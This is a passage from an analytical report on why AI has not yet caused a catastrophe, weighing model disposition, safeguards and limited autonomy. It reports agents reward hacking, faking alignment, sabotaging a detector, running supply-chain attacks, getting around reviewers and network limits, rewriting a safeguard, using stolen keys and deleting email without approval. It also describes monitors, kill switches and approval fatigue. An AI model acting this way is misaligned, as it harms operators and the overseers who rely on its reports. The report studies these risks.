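| Good only while expecting detection or failure | Good | Good | Good while someone is watching | Bad if harm serves the model's goals |

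Good behavior that is limited to situations like those in training can still explain why language models have not yet caused a catastrophe. If models have so far faced only such situations, training may have kept them from doing harm, but that is no reason to expect the same of a model running a power grid. This report instead classes good behavior under safeguards if it depends on the risk of detection, and under lack of opportunity if it depends on the model expecting to fail.

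The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and to pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming.

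Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the wider misconduct. The experiment gives the third premise some support, because training on one habit changed the model's conduct in quite different situations. Good habits might spread in the same way. But the researchers had not expected the bad habit to spread as it did, so developers can't assume that training will generalise in the direction they want.

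### What the audits found

In an alignment audit, testers put a model in situations that tempt it to misbehave and count how often it does. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an early exchange in which Anthropic and OpenAI audited each other's public models. Developers now publish audits in their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

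| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An automatic reviewer blocks a command | The agent retries it or gets around the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets an access error or a policy warning | It looks for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has an easier, forbidden target nearby | It attacks the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
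| A message board contains improper instructions | It follows them | 52% | 0% |
| An office task has ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | It causes an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| A simulated research task concerns the welfare of models | It falsifies data | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI ran the tests of blocked commands, warnings and forbidden targets without its products' safeguards, so the results reflect Astra's own behavior. It built the tests of the reviewer and the warnings after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have practiced on them directly. The forbidden target was a planted service that held a second copy of the answer. Astra left it alone even though it solved the real task only 1.3% of the time.

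Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the last test in the table. The result is based on 10,000 runs for Astra but only 100 for Sol. Apollo does not treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence that the model is well aligned, because Apollo had only three days to test it and Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated.

AISI's simulation gave a very different impression. It concerns supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. AISI built it after agents had attacked real open-source projects. The agent received a hard cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so the agent could not harm anyone.

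Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber filters off. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

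The wording of the task made a large difference. In an earlier result reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's audits but worse in AISI's simulation. A difference in skill may explain part of the reversal, since completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. But skill can't be the whole explanation if Astra was also more willing to begin attacks, and AISI did find a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity for Astra. Evidently, a model's behavior can improve in some situations and get worse in others.

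### Cheating rates across companies

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker on 1 December that compares companies. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. OpenAI's agents were trying to reward hack when they attacked Hugging Face.

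GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's report on TechCrunch's coverage. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The company's own announcement lists a lowest rate of 0.7% for a slightly different group of models. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so the rates below that must come from running the same scenarios repeatedly. They are better evidence of how consistently a model behaves in those scenarios than of how it behaves elsewhere.

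Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls what it publishes, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. It built 12 of the benchmarks with the chip company Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. Nvidia did not help build the reward-hacking benchmark, and its models did badly on it.

The tracker's cheating rates vary too much between companies for training on human text to guarantee good conduct, since all these models learned from such text. The rates also create a problem for the disposition explanation, because even the models that cheat most have caused no known catastrophe. If cheating is a good sign of willingness to do serious harm, something other than disposition has kept those models from causing a catastrophe. If it is a poor sign, the low rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are weak evidence about catastrophe.

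Good conduct involves several separate traits, so an agent that ignores a stranger's malicious instructions may still do harmful things in pursuit of its own task. Gemini 4 Argon did best on a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers succeeded against it only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Trajectory Labs also identified it as the model behind the October attacks on Epoch AI's website.

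Refusing to help people who want to do harm is a separate disposition. The tracker found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken when a user keeps pressing. OpenAI also found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to talk out of their refusals, according to passages of the system card quoted by thezvi. OpenAI adjusted the refusals in response, which partly fixed the problem. Refusals that weaken under repeated requests would stop a casual user but may not stop someone planning mass murder, who is likely to try more than once.

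### When the model knows it is a test

OpenAI treats evaluation awareness as part of "metagaming", a model's broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee its work. It found that metagaming increased in its o3 and later models during training meant to improve their capabilities. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

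In Apollo's tests, 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, included a statement in the reasoning that the model was being evaluated. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting. These figures would miss any case where a model recognised a test without writing so.

An audit provides weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose one model always behaves well, and another behaves well when it recognises a test but misbehaves half the time when it does not. If the second model recognises 90% of tests, it fails 5% of them. The chance that it passes 100 tests in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a clean result favours the first model by about 170 to 1. But if it recognises 99.9% of tests, it has a 95% chance of passing all 100, and the same clean result favours the first model by only 1.05 to 1. An audit can therefore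 still be informative when the model recognises most of the tests, provided that it fails to recognise some of them.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, rather than better as in the example. A model that thinks a situation isn't real may see no reason to be careful. OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated misconduct. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might treat an access error as a puzzle to solve in a test but as an instruction to stop in an office. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them.

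Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it recreated the conditions of its Mythos 5 breach as a test. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped if it had been real.

However, a model's statement that it is in a simulation does not reliably show how it would act outside one. Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of evidence from that incident without the preceding context. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a small sign that its conduct depends on who is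 watching, though Anthropic describes its answers to such questions as inconsistent.

### Conduct in real work

Tests based on real work give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to agents. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Sol and Astra continue from there, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 is conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 is conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

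The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 or above in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%). In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, although its overall rate of misconduct was lower.

Neither model received a level 4 flag. If the monitor catches every such case and the tasks are independent, zero cases in 54,218 tasks puts the true rate below about one in 18,000, with 95% confidence. That is reassuring about any one task, but it still allows up to about 55 cases per million tasks. At the rate measured for level 3, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 level 3 flags.

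The comparison did not eliminate evaluation awareness. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, while the agents that originally did the work had mentioned it in 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned it, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it thought it was being evaluated, although it may have suspected this without saying so.

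Real use also exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the four breaches, because the company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour alignment review.

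CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that short tests are especially likely to miss behaviour that develops over a long job. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tries to reduce this gap by linking tasks into chains that include ordinary temptations, such as the chance to skip a verification step. Forgetting is one cause of trouble in long jobs. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a job went on, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. When a model breaks a rule because it has forgotten it, improving its memory matters more than improving its values. OpenAI also found that improving on tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in later use, so audits can help once developers know what to look for.

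### Defenders and dissenters

Favourable assessments of current models come largely from researchers at the companies that build them. Anthropic regards its four breaches as serious but thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It reports that the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 breach has generally become less common across its released models. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on a test not included in the training. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol and describes alignment as the main way to prevent misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an extra layer.

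The defenders' strongest evidence is that Astra was more capable than Sol and behaved better on nearly all of OpenAI's tests. If greater capability brought out hidden hostile goals, Astra should have done worse. AISI's simulation also offers the defenders some support, because clearer instructions reduced misconduct from 12% to 0.4%. Such a change should help a model that misjudges what its user allows much more than one that is trying to do damage.

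Some critics think the improvement is superficial. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that the company keeps adding training tasks and pressure until it gets the surface behaviour it wants. In August 2026, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by thezvi. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. thezvi argues that the tests become more misleading and the challenge harder with each model, so similar scores mean developers are falling behind.

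The surface-behaviour objection is that models behave well only in situations like their training. Astra's perfect scores on some of OpenAI's new tests are limited evidence against this, because the tests covered the same kinds of misconduct that OpenAI's training had already penalised in other tasks, such as cheating and unauthorised actions. Astra did much worse when AISI presented it with a less familiar temptation. The difference is better explained by good behaviour that depends on similarity to training than by stable good behaviour, unless Astra attacked only because it had worked out that the internet was fake.

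### Does overreach count against the explanation?

In most known cases of misconduct, an agent trying to finish its task meets an obstacle and does something its operator would have forbidden. Whether these cases count against the disposition explanation depends on what training is supposed to have made models unwilling to do.

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that models will not do serious harm for any purpose, since some agents continued to attack companies they had recognised as real. Overreach is compatible with the weaker claim that models have no desire to do harm for its own sake and refuse openly destructive requests, but may do damage while pursuing another goal.

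The weaker claim also explains less, since it can account for the absence of deliberate catastrophes but not of those a model might cause as a side effect. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant has to meet a production target and turns off an alarm that keeps stopping the line. Fifty people could die even though the agent was not trying to hurt anyone. If no such accident has happened, a more likely reason is that few agents control chemical plants.

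A model's restraint may also grow with the stakes. If models cut corners in small matters but stop at grave harm, even thousands of small cases of overreach are weak evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI's office tests give this idea some support. Without instructions on when to ask for confirmation, Sol's rate was 38.0% for unauthorised transactions and 2.9% for destructive actions. Astra's rates were 6.8% and zero. But those situations differed in more than their stakes, and destructive actions may have been less useful for finishing the work.

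Anthropic's edited versions of the Mythos 5 transcript test the idea more directly, because they kept the task the same while strengthening the signs of real harm. Mythos 5 stopped only once it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, which counts against the idea.

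## Safeguards and human oversight

Developers who can't rely on a model's training to prevent harm can also try to stop it with measures outside the model. According to the safeguards explanation, these measures are why no catastrophe has happened. Some stop people who want to misuse a model, and others stop agents that misbehave on their own. A measure that works against one of these threats may do nothing about the other.

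### Stopping a user

The most familiar measure is a filter, a separate program that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and intervenes if it detects something dangerous. SC Media reports that instead of blocking the exchange, OpenAI may send the request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the user for enforcement. Software and people then review the case, weighing how severe the activity was, whether the user has done it before and what the law requires. OpenAI has banned accounts that it linked to criminal and state-sponsored groups.

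A ban comes after the user has received some help. Restricted access acts earlier, because the developer offers a risky model only to customers it has approved, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind-6. But fewer people can then benefit from the model, and the developer has to judge correctly whom to trust.

These measures do little about a misbehaving agent, because its user may have asked for something harmless. Developers instead limit what the agent can reach (containment), make it wait for permission before certain actions (approval), or stop it while it is running (intervention).

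### OpenAI's layers

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how it combines four layers of protection: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. Under this report's definitions, alignment belongs to the disposition explanation, so only the other three count as safeguards.

OpenAI changes the balance between the layers as a model moves from research to its own employees and then to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before each move.

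| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | A sandbox, with no live internet during training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, if employees allow it | Alignment, system-level protections and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers give it | Alignment and system-level controls |

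OpenAI therefore contains a model most tightly when it trusts the model least, and loosens the containment as the model becomes useful. For example, its coding agent, Codex, can run on a customer's own computer. *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that in a typical coding project, the default settings let Codex change files in the project and read most other files on the machine, but not use the network. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions are still possible within those limits and relies on training to prevent them. The safeguards explanation therefore depends partly on the disposition explanation for released agents.

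In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said that it pages its safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

In November it added Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. Once someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests.

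Fast alerts and the ability to stop a run help only if the staff who review the alerts make the right decision. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In June, by contrast, staff had looked into an alert about the ExploitGym tests and advised that the run could continue.

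The September response is good evidence that OpenAI's oversight has improved, but it is one case, and the company reported it itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed any independent test results, how often it has used Control Room, or how many false alarms have stopped a job. Many of these measures also came after the July attack on Hugging Face, so they can't explain why the previous three and a half years passed without a catastrophe.

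### What blocked requests and banned accounts show

Safeguards can explain the absence of a catastrophe only if people or models made competent attempts that were heading for a catastrophe, not some lesser harm, and safeguards stopped those attempts.

Counts of blocked requests show only that people made attempts. A million blocked questions about dangerous pathogens might come almost entirely from students, novelists and curious people. Counts of banned groups have a similar weakness. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. That number doesn't show how many of the groups were competent or whether any wanted to kill people.

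Detailed accounts of single operations are more useful, because they can show how far the attackers got and what stopped them.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so Claude's trained refusals did not prevent the attacks.

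Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group also seems to have passed some of its access to other teams, and banning accounts would not by itself have ended that access.

This is the best public example of a developer's safeguards stopping a competent operation. But the group wanted information, and spies usually have good reason to keep a target's systems running, so cutting short this espionage campaign isn't evidence that monitoring averted a catastrophe. Claude's lack of skill also hindered the campaign, since it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, which the operators then had to check.

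No developer's safeguard seems to have interfered with the operation that Amazon described in November 2026, which began on 8 September and targeted universities in East Asia outside mainland China. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the agents ran on Cairn, a free program for directing AI agents that security testers can use to look for weaknesses. The operator, whom Amazon links to China, gave the agents a list of addresses and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a target.

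At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours attacking a poorly protected database server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. All of this failed. They then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and went from studying the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they gained full control of the server. The operator stepped in for one session, to direct them at other machines in a second university's network.

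OpenAI allows its staff more than those 11 minutes to judge a serious alert. But nearly a day of failed attacks came first, which a monitor could have noticed. Amazon learned of the operation only because the operator had left a Cairn server open to the public without a password.

Other security companies have found criminals using Cairn. Gambit Security reconstructed a campaign against online retailers whose attacker used Cairn and two similar tools to compromise at least 27 companies. In October and November, Amazon tracked attackers using ARTEX, another free tool of this kind. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the attackers' agents stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for further thefts.

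| Operation | Known result | How investigators learned of it | Apparent aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic detected the misuse of Claude | Espionage |
| Universities | Full control of a server at one university, and probably a compromised server at another | The operator left a server open | Access to the networks |
| Online retailers | At least 27 companies compromised and over 600,000 card records stolen | Gambit Security examined the attacker's server | Money |
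| ARTEX campaigns | Stolen keys, from an unknown share of hundreds of targets | The agents sent requests to Amazon's decoys | Mainly access to AI models |

A model developer uncovered only the first of these. But the list understates how well safeguards work, because outside security companies can't find an attack that a filter stopped at the first request.

Attackers have also made extensive use of commercial services, where developers can apply all their safeguards. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several such services to compromise over 600 network security devices in more than 55 countries. If safeguards failed to stop a campaign of that size, they probably don't stop nearly every competent attack. They may still work better against biological weapons than against hacking, where a legitimate security tester and a criminal can make the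 same request.

### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

Open-weight models come close to an experiment that nobody will run on purpose, in which every safeguard is removed to see whether a catastrophe follows. People can run them without the developer's filters, bans or monitoring, although any reluctance the models learned in training may remain.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months, and AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If developers' safeguards have prevented a catastrophe, the danger should rise sharply once open-weight models acquire the necessary skills. Adding AISI's lag to the dates when closed models reached two levels of cyber ability gives a rough timetable for when open-weight models should reach them.

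| Ability | Best closed models | Open-weight models, if the lag holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking into a weakly defended network | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| Breaking into a hardened network that nobody is watching | July 2026 | November 2026 to February 2027 |

Copying could shorten the lag. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a second model on a leading model's output without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model can learn dangerous skills without inheriting the safeguards. The leading model's private reasoning is especially useful for such training. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks recovered it 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with its new ones.

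No known catastrophe has followed, but this is weak evidence about the risk from cyberattacks, because by early December open-weight models had probably been able to break into weakly defended networks for only one to four months. Even if they were causing one catastrophe a year on average, the probability of seeing none would be 92% after one month and 72% after four.

For biological weapons, more time has passed, but the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about safeguards. If the general lag applies to biology, open-weight models should have caught up with the leading models of mid-2025 around the end of that year. But in the laboratory trial, those leading models gave novices no clear advantage even with their safety classifiers off. If models at that level can't help much, removing their safeguards should not cause a catastrophe.

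Smaller harms might give an earlier signal. The UK's NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, which fits the timetable, but closed models were improving too. Cairn and ARTEX only direct a model, so their popularity doesn't show that attackers were running open-weight ones. The ARTEX thieves stole access to AI services run by others, perhaps because they wanted better models than they could run themselves, or perhaps just to avoid paying.

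**Few people want mass harm.** The attackers in these cases wanted secrets, money or access. Some of the ARTEX operators told their agents to avoid government websites and targets in mainland China, which suggests they were trying to stay out of trouble. If very few people want to cause mass deaths, removing a safeguard will have little visible effect for years. Suppose five people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and an unrestricted model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.05 to 0.25 a year, but the chance of a year without one falls only from 95% to 77%.

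**Slow adoption.** Criminals may not use a capable model until they have found the hardware to run it, built tools around it and learned what it can do. This delay appears to be shrinking for cyberattacks. Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to report attacks using Cairn. Another company, NorForge, found three groups using it, the largest of which had run more than 1,100 attack projects.

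Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, even with a model's instructions. Cyberattacks involve fewer physical obstacles, so they are a better test of safeguards.

Slow adoption of open-weight models could hide the importance of safeguards on popular closed models. A malicious person who would ask ChatGPT for help may never download an open-weight model, so years without a catastrophe from open-weight models would not prove that ChatGPT's filters were unnecessary. However, a shortage of malicious people and the difficulty of laboratory work restrain users of closed models just as much. If either is enough to keep open-weight models from causing a catastrophe, it was probably enough to keep closed models of similar ability from causing one too, and the filters have so far made little difference.

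The experiment provides less evidence about misbehaving agents, because a company that downloads an open-weight model can put its own sandbox and monitors around it even if the developer's safeguards are absent.

### Whether people really check what agents do

Many systems ask a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. This should be a strong safeguard, since a person who understands a dangerous command can refuse it. How well it works depends on how often people look closely instead of just clicking "yes", and there is very little public evidence about that.

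The most detailed figures come from OpenAI and concern a machine that replaces the human approver. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that reviews Codex's actions whenever they would cross the boundary of its sandbox. Their illustration from internal use follows 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval.
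- 720 would cross the boundary and go to the reviewer.
- The reviewer approves 713 of these and rejects seven.
- After four of the rejections, Codex finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

Under manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests. At ten seconds each, that would take two hours, nearly all of it spent approving harmless commands. Someone who approved everything without reading it would still agree with the automatic reviewer 99% of the time, so a company can't tell from a high approval rate whether a person is reviewing carefully. To find out, it would have to include some requests that the person should reject and count how many they caught.

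OpenAI's account suggests that people find approving an agent's requests tiresome. Users frustrated by constant requests switch to a Full Access mode, in which the agent no longer has to ask and the environment enforces no limits. Strict approval rules can therefore leave an agent with less oversight than mild ones. The automatic reviewer is meant to prevent this by stopping to ask a person about 200 times less often. OpenAI says the reviewer still catches many of the actions people would want stopped, but it may miss more than a few.

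The espionage campaign provides some real examples of people reviewing and approving an agent's work. In one example from Anthropic's report, GTG-1002's operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results of one to four hours of work before they approved an attack. In another, they spent five to twenty minutes reviewing two to six hours of work. They had strong reason to check carefully because Claude sometimes made up its results. An office worker supervising an agent that is nearly always right has much less reason to read closely.

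Human approval is therefore a doubtful explanation for the lack of a catastrophe. People may have refused some very dangerous actions, but there are no public figures on how many, and the users who gave their agents the most freedom no longer received approval requests.

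## Limited autonomy

Even without checking an agent's work, people can limit it by giving it few means of doing damage. According to the autonomy explanation, people have so far limited nearly all agents this way.

### Four parts of autonomy

"Autonomy" covers several things that can vary separately:

- Permissions: what the agent's accounts and tools allow it to do.
- Unsupervised time: how long it works before a person looks at the result.
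- Number: how many agents run at once.
- Stakes: how much damage could follow from a mistake in the systems they touch.

An agent's permissions are what the software lets it do, which may be more than its user told it to do. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting messages without approval, apparently because the software lost her instruction when it condensed her very large inbox to fit the model's working memory. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The same article reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2%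 of test runs. Judging autonomy by users' instructions would therefore underestimate it.

The number of agents depends on how people organise the work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a range from one person directing one agent to a program that keeps assigning agents jobs from a queue, with a person stepping in only when something fails.

An agent can have a lot of autonomy on tasks that carry little risk. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated 998,481 actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while looking up patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4.

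A catastrophe requires high risk and high autonomy together. Thirty thousand agents that could at worst crash a website add nothing to n, the number of openings in the product model, while a single agent running a chlorine plant might add a great deal. Anthropic found only a few groups of actions that combined high risk with high autonomy. The riskiest group it lists involved hiding code that steals credentials (6.0 for risk, 8.0 for autonomy), and Anthropic believes many actions of this kind were tests.

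### The argument that adoption is slow

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for expecting autonomy to stay limited. It distinguishes inventing a method, such as the language model, from developing products that use it and from people adopting those products. Invention can be fast, but AI affects the world mainly through adoption, which depends on how quickly organisations, habits and laws change. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

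Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Developers have to learn how a system fails before anyone can safely rely on it, and some failures appear only in real use. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because letting them learn by trial and error on the road would have been too dangerous. Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, often enforce this caution. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite their earlier survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption lags invention by decades in this kind of work, and they expect it to stay slow wherever the consequences are serious.

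Their main example is a tool from Epic, which sells medical-records software to hospitals. The tool warns doctors that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In the tests, the tool was partly detecting that a doctor had already made the diagnosis, which doesn't help doctors who have yet to make it.

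The example shows why a hospital should distrust a good test result. It is weaker evidence that hospitals wait before adopting a tool, since some were already using this one. Even there, the tool had little autonomy, because it could only send alerts and doctors decided on the treatment.

### The reply

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They also point to xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and was back in use soon after xAI took it down.

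Doctors' use of language models shows that people adopt them quickly even in dangerous work. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides what to do, and the chatbot has no access to the patient. Bad advice could kill someone, but probably one patient at a time, which would stay below the threshold for a catastrophe. The two sides are measuring different things, since people can be quick to take advice from models and still be slow to give them control.

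The forecasters have the better argument about which companies matter, because an average adoption rate is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. If 990 of 1,000 water companies refuse to let agents run their pumps and ten agree, the typical company is cautious, but an accident at one of the ten could still be a catastrophe.

They also name the adopters they consider most important: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of their own use of AI and can easily start using a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this matters less than it seems, because they think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence against that premise. Agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so slow adoption by OpenAI's customers could not have prevented the attack.

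There is less disagreement about heavy industry. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where someone has to build robots or refit a factory. But it doesn't expect the barriers to last, partly because it thinks AI will help people overcome them.

### What people now let agents do

Several measurements from the past year show people giving agents more freedom. The figures in the table come from Anthropic, from a McKinsey survey described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), and from OpenAI's internal assessment, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

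| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns exceed | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Smaller firms that are scaling agents | About 22% (2025) | 22% (2026) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
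| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finish without human intervention | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents finish without human intervention | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

**Ordinary users.** Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and a turn lasts from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Long turns were rare, and half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention.

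The longest turns lengthened steadily, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is the best direct evidence for the first half of the autonomy explanation, that people withheld freedom that models could have used. The second half, that a catastrophe would have been markedly more likely otherwise, needs other evidence, because more freedom to fix bugs in a shopping website, for example, would not have put fifty lives at risk.

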